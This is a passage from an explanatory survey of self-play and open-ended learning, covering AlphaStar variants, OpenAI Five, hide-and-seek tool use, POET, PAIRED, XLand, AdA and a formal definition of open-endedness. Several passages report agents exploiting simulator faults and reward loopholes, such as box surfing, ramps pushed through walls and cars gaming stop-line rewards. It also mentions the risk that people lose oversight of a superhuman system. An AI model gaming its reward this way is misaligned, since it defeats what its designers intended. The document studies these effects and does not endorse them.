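Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar gradually stopped beating the main agent. They suggest that as the main agent gets stronger, an exploiter searching freely from its starting point becomes less likely to find a winning strategy. This supports the less favourable reading of DeepMind's result, although their copy used less computing power and ran for only ten days.

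The ROA-Star system gives each exploiter a particular strategy to work on until its next reset. Some exploiters get a strategy that the main agent already wins with, and start as copies of the main agent so that they can look for small errors in its play. Others get strategies that the main agent carries out poorly. ROA-Star also uses a network to predict what the opponent is hiding, and rewards agents for scouting that improves this prediction.

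Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with a copy of AlphaStar after training each for ten days with the same resources. The opponents were all the saved players from both leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% in its worst matchup. A 70% average would look good in a rating table, even though at least one opponent beat the AlphaStar copy almost every time.

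Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of test that AlphaStar had lacked, in which three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star after its full 50 days of training and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star was ahead early against all three, but its win rate fell as they tried more strategies, and the series ended 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that worked every time. That is fair for 20 games, but the professionals' results were still improving, so the final scores may overstate how well the agent would do in a longer series.

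### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero, who gets stronger by collecting gold and experience, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per game, with five copies of one network controlling the five heroes.

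It had no league and no exploiters. In 80% of training games the latest version played itself, and in the other 20% it played a past version, to avoid forgetting how to beat a wide variety of opponents. Each past version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the program chose it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. If it won, the score changed to

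$$q_i \leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the program picks some versions less often than others, so each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats that version. The result is similar to AlphaStar's prioritised sampling, since opponents that the agent beats easily drop out of use. When progress was fast, nearly all the chosen opponents were recent, and when it slowed, much older versions came back into play.

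Berner and colleagues do not compare this with pure self-play, so the effect of the 20% is unknown. Irpan suggests that Dota 2 might need less protection against cycling than StarCraft II because both teams choose their heroes openly before the game, which settles much of the strategy, whereas StarCraft players develop their strategies out of their opponent's sight. OpenAI also randomised the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, which gave the agent varied games even against itself.

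OpenAI Five did not learn from recorded human games, but OpenAI supplied human knowledge in other ways, so the result conflicts less with AlphaStar's 149 Elo than it seems to. The agent earned rewards for gold, kills and damaged buildings as well as for winning. Fixed scripts, based partly on human practice, controlled which items it bought and which abilities it improved. The game was also simpler than usual, with 17 of its 117 heroes.

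In a small experiment, OpenAI removed the extra rewards and kept only the reward for the final result. The agent improved more slowly but still learned to beat a hand-written program that could defeat beginners. It developed useful behaviour from scratch through competition, but scripts still made the long-term choices about what to buy. A similar choice, which units to build, made exploration very hard in StarCraft II.

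### Scale, results and how people won

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019, using up to 1,536 GPUs for learning and up to 172,800 CPU cores for running games. OpenAI says the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it faced the world champions.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won three of eight games against strong human teams. The audience had chosen its heroes in one of the five losses, and two others came at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. All three wins took less than 25 minutes, and all five losses took more than 35. At this stage the agent relied on early group fights and could not recover if it fell behind. The Wire reported that its heroes tended to stay together even when they had no reason to, and that opponents exploited this. OpenAI responded that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripts.

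Over the next eight months, the agent learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. From October onwards, it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 win over the world champions, OG, in April 2019.

The agent that beat OG was still well short of what the method could do. OpenAI had changed the game version, the network and the training settings more than twenty times during the run, adapting the existing network each time instead of starting again. It then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth as much compute, won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG, and was still improving when OpenAI stopped. The original agent had levelled off because of its training history, not because the game or self-play had reached a limit.

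Five days after the match with OG, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it. The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 teams. Its win rate was 99.4%, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

The agent did not learn during the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so players could keep exploiting any weakness they found. Vice reported that players had found it bad at split-pushing, or attacking the enemy's defences along several routes at once, which resembles its reluctance to split up the year before. According to GamesBeat, only a few teams won two or three games in a row, but one team won ten. If humans had had the same 1% chance of winning every game, ten straight wins would have been practically impossible, so that team had almost certainly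 found a reliable way to beat an agent that had just defeated the world champions.

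## Hide-and-seek: tools and counter-tools from competition, 2019

Large teams spent years designing the commercial games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In March 2019, Leibo and colleagues argued that AI research was becoming dependent on this kind of work. An agent in a fixed environment, such as their example of Go with one player, gets only as clever as the environment requires, so researchers who wanted cleverer agents had to keep building new environments. Leibo and colleagues called this the "problem problem" and proposed letting the problems arise from agents competing and cooperating with one another. Six months later, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use boxes and ramps as tools.

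### How rivals and groups create problems

Leibo and colleagues distinguish a strategy from its implementation. "Hide behind something" is a strategy, and its implementation is the sequence of small movements that gets a box into the right place, which is often harder to learn. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best response changes, and that player has to learn the movements to carry it out. Even a game with few strategies can therefore give an agent a lot to learn.

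A changing opponent also makes an agent try new things. Reinforcement learning usually involves a trade-off between exploitation, doing what has worked best so far, and exploration, trying something else in case it works better. Suppose a hider escapes 80% of the time when it runs and 50% of the time when it crouches behind a box, so it runs. If the seekers get better at chasing and running now works only 30% of the time, the hider will switch to boxes and reach situations it has never met. It explores while still just doing what works best, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation".

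The argument applies only if the agent already has a passable alternative. The hider in this example can switch because crouching behind a box already works half the time. When AlphaStar's agents trained without human games, they had no such alternative and learned little from competition alone.

Challenges can also arise within a group. If several herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, but if they all do so, they ruin it. The group can agree to punish overgrazing, but punishing people takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to the others. The group then needs a second rule to make people enforce the first, and the second rule needs enforcing too. Leibo and colleagues think this can produce a long series of increasingly complex problems. Hide-and-seek tests only the challenges that come from rivals, because teammates in OpenAI's game share a reward and have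 no conflict to resolve.

They also warn that cycling or forgetting can leave an autocurriculum endlessly repeating the same challenges without leading to anything new.

Animals have had arms races throughout evolution without accumulating inventions as people have. Leibo and colleagues suggest that cultural memory explains the difference. People copy one another accurately enough for one invention to build on the last, and a large population is less likely to lose a technique when a single expert dies. Leibo and colleagues also ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not".

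### The rules of the game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Two teams of one to three agents each play in a simulated square arena with fixed walls and rooms and movable boxes and ramps. Agents can move, grab and drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. If the seekers can see a hider in 36 of those steps, each hider finishes with 72 points and each seeker with −72.

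Agents earned nothing for touching, moving or locking objects. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area. The agents started from random weights and learned by self-play. One network controlled both teams, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory.

### Six phases

The agents went through six phases. The date of the last phase comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the other figures come from the paper.

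| Phase | Team | What it learned | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | To flee and to pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | To drag boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | To push a ramp against a fort and climb in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | To drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
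| Box surfing | Seekers | To climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | To lock every box before building | 458 million |

Each phase gave the other team a reason to learn the next. Building a fort helps hiders little against seekers that wander at random, because the hiders are out of sight much of the time anyway. Once the seekers can chase, running away no longer works and hiders benefit from building walls.

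Ramps follow the same pattern. A seeker gains nothing by climbing one while the hiders are in the open, but once the hiders shut themselves in a fort, climbing is the only way to see them. Seekers took 75 million games to learn this. The hiders needed only another 10 million to learn to keep the ramps away from the seekers, probably because they already knew how to drag and lock objects. In some games they took the ramps into the fort.

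Box surfing emerged after another 270 million games. The seekers could no longer move the ramps, but they could still climb them. A seeker had to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab the box it was standing on, and then move towards the fort. The early steps bring no reward, and each takes the seeker away from its search. This works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't on the ground, and any box it is holding moves with it.

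The hiders added new behaviour to the old, which is the accumulation that Leibo and colleagues hoped for. At the end of training, they still built forts, but they locked the other objects first.

Baker and colleagues thought ramp defence would be the final phase. If they had stopped the run at 300 million games, they would have reported four phases and a plateau. They would not have seen the mistake in the rewards, which OpenAI notes are as ambiguous as a self-play win rate. The researchers instead tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures suit hide-and-seek, but another environment would need new ones.

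### What the sequence depended on

With the standard settings, the agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Larger batches greatly shortened training time, but the number of games needed changed little as long as batches contained at least 32,000 stretches. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allowed. The first successful uses of a tool may be so rare that a small batch contains too few to outweigh random variation.

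Baker and colleagues also randomised the number of agents, the objects and the layout from game to game. When they reduced this variation, fewer phases appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for running away behind a box they carried as a shield. Training also took far more games when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or when there were fewer long boxes, which make good walls.

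*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, explains that the first arena had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, and the seekers could not learn a counter because none existed. The researchers had to add boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the arena before the longer sequence of strategies could develop.

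Human design therefore had some influence on the sequence. Nobody specified forts or ramps as goals, but people chose a world in which each strategy had a counter, and fixed that world when a strategy had none.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Researchers also use "intrinsic motivation" to get agents to learn without a set task. In the version that Baker and colleagues tested most closely, the agent has no opponent. The program counts how often the agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching states it has rarely visited.

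The agents' behavior depended on what the program counted as a state. When it counted only the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes, since that was the only way to reach a new state. When it counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with the objects much less, because there were many easier ways to reach a new state. They moved things around without apparent purpose and did not build shelters.

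OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better as environments become more complex. The comparison supports this for one arena, where "better" means producing behaviour that people recognise as useful. It does not isolate the effect of an adaptive opponent. To measure that, researchers would need to train seekers against a fixed collection of fort-building hiders and see whether the seekers learned to use ramps. The seekers might learn this sooner, but researchers would first have to produce hiders that build forts.

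### Do the skills carry over?

Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek helped agents learn other things. They retrained the agents on five new tasks in the same simulated physics:

- counting how many objects had moved out of sight to the left or right
- finding and locking a hidden box, then returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order that the agent had to discover
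- dragging boxes onto marked spots
- building a shelter around a cylinder

On the two locking tasks and the task of moving boxes to marked spots, hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than agents that started from random weights and agents that started from intrinsic-motivation training. They had no advantage on counting or shelter building.

The shelter result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI says the agents clearly had the skill but could not use it in a new context with only a little retraining. Baker and colleagues suspect the network had tied its skills too closely to hide-and-seek. Where earlier training helped, the agent may have reused general ways of perceiving and remembering objects. To do better on the remaining tasks, it would have had to reuse a whole skill.

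The gains were not drastic even on the three successful tasks. Hide-and-seek is strong evidence that competition can produce new kinds of behaviour, but only weak evidence that it produces skills that transfer to other tasks. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, raised the same distinction with Quanta Magazine, asking whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of people and higher animals to deal with situations they have never met. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the experiment, said it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge as people do.

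### After the sixth phase

Baker and colleagues report no seventh phase. They describe the strategy space as "inherently bounded" and say this version of the game will probably not go beyond six phases.

The researchers had wrongly expected the fourth phase, ramp defence, to be the last, so their expectation alone doesn't settle whether the sixth, surf defence, is. But the seekers are in a worse position after the sixth phase. After ramp defence, they could still move boxes. After surf defence, a hider team that plays well has locked every box and ramp before the seekers can move, and the seekers can't unlock them, so they have nothing left to build with.

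The agents might still have found another fault in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues list several exploits, including one in which hiders push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle so that it passes through the wall and leaves the arena. Box surfing was also an exploit, since a person standing on a crate cannot drag it across the floor. In a more realistic simulator, the run might have ended with ramp defence after about 110 million games. The number of phases therefore depends on the objects and physics that the designers supplied, including errors in the physics.

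Hide-and-seek is limited by more than its number of objects, because one team can disable all of the other's tools before the contest starts. Once it does so reliably, there is little left to respond to. Go has only stones and a board, yet self-play has kept improving at it for years. Baker and colleagues also tried versions of hide-and-seek with extra objects and objectives, which also led to tool use. This fits the idea that the agents had run out of useful things to do in the original arena, though only a much longer run could test it directly. Other researchers have since tried to remove the limit by generating new environments as the agents learn.

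### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already had extensive knowledge of the world, to control one hider and one seeker. The hider arranges the scene first, and then the seeker takes over. Both act by writing short Python programs. They see only computer-generated images from their own viewpoints, whereas the 2019 agents received the exact positions of the objects in view.

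After every round of five games, each role reviews its programs and what it saw, works out what went wrong, and adds notes to a written "playbook" that it reads in the next round. The playbooks started empty, and the model's weights did not change. Hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers were climbing over walls with a ramp by round 10, after at most 50. In one game a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

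The corresponding figures in 2019 were 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against treating the ratio between the two sets of figures as a measure of relative learning efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover how objects behave and that ramps are useful, while GPT-6 Astra had learned about ramps and walls from its training data and only had to work out how to use them through a camera. Its training data probably also included accounts of the 2019 experiment, so it may have known the strategies in advance.

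It is also unclear how much the opponent contributed. Chi and colleagues used the same method in four worlds without an opponent, and the agents improved there too. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. An agent driving a loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. These results are noisy because each round was a single game, but they suggest that reviewing mistakes and keeping notes can produce fast improvement without competition. The last milestone reported for hide-and-seek is ramp use, so the experiment does not show whether pretrained agents would get beyond the sixth phase.

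### Self-play with physical robots

Box surfing would fail on a real floor. This is a general problem for robots trained in simulation, because a policy that wins by exploiting a simulator fault is useless outside the simulator. Several groups have still used self-play to train robots.

The most publicised result comes from the company Skild AI, whose *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) described a humanoid robot that learned soccer by playing recent versions of itself in simulation, with scoring as its only objective. Skild says the simulated player could barely walk at first, then learned to get up after a fall, and eventually to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. The company transferred the policy to a real robot after 140 years of simulated play. It published videos but no scores, and no comparison with a robot trained another way.

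Skild first trained the policy's underlying model, S1, on human videos and other demonstrations. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) adds that drills based on human reference movements came before the self-play stage. As with AlphaStar, human examples gave the learner a starting point that competition could improve.

Drone racing provides better evidence because it includes a comparison. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained some drones to win races against each other and others to fly alone, rewarded for progress along the racing line. Both groups had the same simulator, hardware and random variations in training. The competing drones learned to fly at the limits of their hardware, to overtake and to block. They outperformed the solo drones, especially on courses with obstacles,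 and their policies transferred more reliably to real flight. They could also cope to some degree with opponents they had not trained against.

The choice of opponents matters for robots too. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a robotic platform for Klask, a small table game in which players steer magnetic pieces to knock a ball into a goal. Training only against the best opponent was unstable because the opponents were too alike. Drawing them from a pool of past versions worked, whether the program chose at random or favoured recent versions. When it favoured recent versions, each was 0.9 times as likely to appear as the next newer one, so a version ten places back still appeared about a third as often as the latest.

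An agent's past versions may still share its habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated cars that learned to drive among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data. In tests, they almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues had a similar weakness with unfamiliar partners. On real roads, the cars' unfamiliar partners would be human drivers, who may not give way.

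## Environments that adapt to the learner and the study of open-endedness, since 2019

OpenAI's hide-and-seek players adapted to one another, but their arena stayed the same and they seemed to run out of things to learn in it. One way to address this is to change the world as well as the opponents during training. Hillis had done something similar in 1990, when he evolved test cases alongside sorting networks. From 2019, several groups applied the idea to simulated worlds in which neural networks learn to walk, navigate and use objects.

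Their larger aim was open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs. The usual model is biological evolution, which has been producing new problems and new solutions for billions of years. For example, tall trees are a problem for animals that eat leaves, and giraffes are one solution.

### POET: obstacle courses that evolve

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe a program from Uber AI Labs that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged agents to cross them. A course can contain gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and a short list of numbers sets how wide, high or rough these are. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least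 230.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It builds up a collection of as many as 20 courses, each with its own walker, by repeating three steps:

1. **Mutate the courses.** Any course whose walker scores at least 200 can have offspring, which are copies with small random changes, such as slightly wider gaps. POET makes 512 of these at a time. It discards those that are too hard (the walker scores below 50) or too easy (above 300), and gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has. When the collection is full, the oldest courses make way for new ones.
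2. **Train the walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course.
3. **Transfer walkers between courses.** POET tries out walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one run of POET, the walker on the flat course had learned to move forward without fully standing up, which worked well enough on flat ground. A mutated version of the course had small stumps, and the walker there kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied this walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached 309. About half of all attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded.

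Wang and colleagues also tested whether walkers could learn POET's hardest courses directly. They trained new walkers from scratch, with the same learning algorithm, on each of three courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the rough hills and 13.6 on the high stumps, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers had learned to go forward and stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because a walker loses 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still.

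A gradual approach did better. The researchers started each walker on flat ground and made the course a little more like the target each time the walker mastered it. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of difficulty but fell well short on the other two. Without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest grade. A walker may therefore need skills from a course that doesn't look like a step towards the target.

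The comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets were courses POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They also gave the gradual method only as much training as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors. This leaves out the training POET used on the other branches it was exploring. A full run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

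A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), concedes that the original had not overcome the field's old difficulty of balancing creativity with optimisation.

### PAIRED: levels that are hard but possible

POET finds suitable courses by making hundreds of candidates and using hand-set thresholds to discard most of them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a neural network to design the levels. Choosing the network's reward is difficult, because if it is rewarded whenever the learner fails, it can build impossible levels, such as a maze with the goal walled in. Placing the walls at random avoids this problem but rarely produces anything resembling a maze.

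Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner. The "protagonist" is the agent they want to train, the "antagonist" is the second learner, and the "adversary" is the network that designs the levels. Both learners attempt each level $\theta$, and the adversary's reward is the regret,

$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

where $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ is the antagonist's score and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ the protagonist's. The antagonist also trains to increase this gap, while the protagonist trains to reduce it.

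Suppose an agent that reaches the goal scores 100 minus the number of steps it took, and an agent that fails scores 0.

| Level | Protagonist | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Goal behind a wall, 20 steps away | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Long maze, goal 60 steps away | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the adversary were rewarded only for the protagonist's failure, the last three levels would be equally good, and the walled-in goal would be the safest choice because the protagonist could never learn to solve it. With regret as the reward, the adversary gets nothing for the walled-in goal because the antagonist fails too. It gets the most for the goal behind a wall, which is the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to walk round the wall, the regret there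 falls to 0 and the long maze becomes the best choice. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone setting thresholds.

Regret normally means the gap between a score and the best possible score. PAIRED only compares the protagonist's score with the antagonist's, so the adversary gets no reward for a level that is solvable but too hard for both of them. That changes only when one of the two improves enough to score better on it.

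Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and antagonist settle on a joint best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist on a best response to them, then the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They illustrate why this is a sensible goal with two policies on two levels. One scores 0 on both levels, and the other scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximising the worst score would select the first policy, even though it gives up 100 points on the first level to avoid losing 1 on the second. Its worst regret is therefore 100, compared with 1 for the second policy, so minimising worst-case regret selects the second. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium.

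In the experiments, the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point on a grid. It built longer mazes as training went on, and the agents learned to solve longer ones. The agents then faced unfamiliar mazes designed by people. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On another called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each percentage is based on 50 trials. PAIRED agents clearly did better than the others, but they still failed most trials on both mazes.

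### XLand: millions of games in one simulator

DeepMind combined changing worlds with changing opponents on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Each task combines a landscape, the policies of the other players, and a goal for each player, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

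A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than $10^{16}$ layouts, and there are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games. Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the program tests each one first. It runs the task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that moves at random. It keeps the task if the agent seldom scores high but reliably beats the random player, and the random player scores low. The thresholds for these three conditions change during training. A population of agents trains with different thresholds, and when one agent clearly outperforms another, the weaker agent is replaced by a copy of the stronger one with slightly altered thresholds.

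DeepMind trained five such populations in succession. Each one began by imitating the previous generation's best agent and also played against it, much as AlphaStar's agents played against past members of the league. The first two generations used an unusual single-player form of self-play, in which the agent earned a reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged the agent to try changing things, which an agent rewarded only for achieving its goal may learn to avoid.

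In a test of early training, an agent needed 16 billion steps to score on 84% of unfamiliar tasks. At XLand's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that takes a little under four days. By the end of the fifth generation, the agent had trained on 700,000 different games. DeepMind tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks, and it scored on 95% of them, including every task on which a person can score.

"Scoring" is a low bar, because it only requires achieving the goal in one of a game's 900 time steps. A set of 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, is a better measure of skill. On average, the agent achieved its goal in 585 of the 900 steps, at least 65% of the best possible result.

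Agents did significantly worse when the researchers removed the filter that chose their training tasks, and without either the filter or the game of doing and undoing, they learned nothing useful. This is a more direct comparison of fixed and adaptive training than hide-and-seek provided. It mainly shows that an agent can fail to start learning when most tasks in a fixed mixture are too hard or too easy. It doesn't show how far an agent could get on a well-chosen fixed set.

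The filter also changed what the agents practised. Stooke and colleagues found that, although nobody had programmed this progression, later training involved stronger opponents, more competitive games and tasks that required more changes to the world before any reward.

### AdA: learning the rules by experiment

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added hidden rules to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may disappear and leave a purple cube. The agent, called AdA, often has to find out which objects combine, avoid combinations that use up something it needs, and then quickly repeat the ones that work. The new version of XLand has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

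AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so what it discovers in one attempt can help in the next. Its network's weights stay fixed during a test, but the network has already learned in training a general way to experiment and remember the results. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning.

One of AdA's two methods for choosing tasks estimates regret without a second agent, using errors in AdA's own predictions. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and adds a new randomly drawn task if its estimate is higher than the lowest already there. The other method resembles XLand's filter, except that it compares AdA with a player that does nothing. Most randomly drawn tasks teach AdA little, and both methods greatly improved its performance compared with training on random tasks.

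AdA could work out unfamiliar, hand-designed tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks all improved its performance. The unfamiliar tasks still used XLand's physics and objects, so these results don't show that AdA could adapt as quickly elsewhere.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

POET, XLand and AdA all aim at open-endedness, but describing it as producing "new and interesting" things is too vague to test. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition based on prediction. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as the successive policies of a Go program. An observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and then predicts artifact $T$, a later one. The prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb E$ means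 its average over any randomness.

The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, however much the observer has seen, and whichever future artifact we pick, a still later one will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

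A system is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. In a simple version, the screen has one pixel, which is black or white with equal probability in each frame. We can measure the observer's error as $-\log_2$ of the probability they gave to the colour that appeared. An observer who starts out 90% sure of white has an average error of 1.74 bits. As the observer learns that both colours are equally likely, the error falls towards 1 bit, so the noise is learnable. But if we hold the observer's beliefs fixed at any point, frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 10, so the noise is not novel, even though no one can predict it.

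A television is novel but not learnable if someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels. Each switch can surprise the observer, but studying the earlier channels doesn't help to predict the next.

The definition sets no minimum for how much harder to predict later artifacts must be. If the prediction error rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on, approaching 1, the series still counts as novel. A system could therefore meet the definition forever while the increases shrank almost to nothing, which in practice would look like a plateau.

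A system can also meet the definition for a limited period. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA is open-ended for about a month of training, after which its novelty starts to level off. They attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's network, and think that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much compute. (They put the number of task variants at 25 billion, far below $10^{40}$. The 25 billion may refer to the pool of tasks that DeepMind generated before training.) They expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every kind of terrain that its list of numbers can describe.

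### Why AlphaGo counts as open-ended

Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo as open-ended from the point of view of strong human players because it was novel and learnable. It won with moves that professionals would rarely have played, and people improved by studying its games. Later versions could still beat a person who had learned from the earlier ones.

They also call AlphaGo narrow. The rules of Go make it easy to tell whether a new strategy works, but they limit AlphaGo's discoveries to Go. Self-play of this kind can't produce science or technology that depends on combining ideas from different fields.

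Whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would find no version of it novel, since none could beat them. An average amateur would be surprised sooner than a professional, but would eventually stop learning anything from its increasingly strange moves. AlphaGo's open-endedness must end at perfect play, if not before. An open-ended system can also leave parts of the game unexplored. Amateurs, for example, can learn simple strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero.

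### The case that superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues use "artificial superhuman intelligence" to mean a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. People and societies acquire new knowledge by inventing things, testing them and building on the results. Such a system would have to be able to do this too, so they conclude that it must be open-ended.

They argue that training a language model on a fixed collection of text does not give it this ability. An observer who had learned all the patterns in the text would find nothing new in the model's output. The model may seem endlessly novel to people only because nobody can remember that much text.

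Hughes and colleagues think a system would learn to make discoveries more efficiently by forming hypotheses, testing them and learning from the results than by training on a large dataset. A large enough dataset could work in principle, but written records seldom preserve the whole process by which an idea develops. Language models could contribute a broad sense of what people find interesting and an ability to produce sensible variations on existing ideas, both of which POET and AdA lack. The suggested methods include reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and having models generate their own tasks.

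Hughes and colleagues make a good case that superhuman AI would need to make discoveries, but a weaker one that the discoveries must never run out. A system could surpass people at a wide range of tasks and then level off, as a Go program eventually must. They also define open-endedness relative to an observer, so a system whose discoveries had become too difficult for people to learn from would no longer be open-ended for them, though it could still be superhuman. The researchers recognise that people might lose track of such a system and treat this as a safety problem, because people can't properly oversee work they don't understand.

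### Whether open-endedness can be measured

Some researchers doubt that any measure can capture open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues cite Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros, who emphasised the role of subjective judgement in 2016, and Stepney and Hickinbotham's 2023 paper *On the open-endedness of detecting open-endedness*. If two observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended without either being wrong, open-endedness does not seem to be an objective property of the system.

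A measure chosen in advance can also miss the most interesting product of an open-ended system, which may be something that nobody thought to measure. For example, OpenAI measured how hide-and-seek agents used boxes and ramps, which could have missed a new strategy that involved neither, such as a system of signals. Hughes and colleagues' definition has this weakness because it requires the observer to choose how to score predictions before knowing anything about the system. Without that rule, an observer could ignore the system's output and judge something else.

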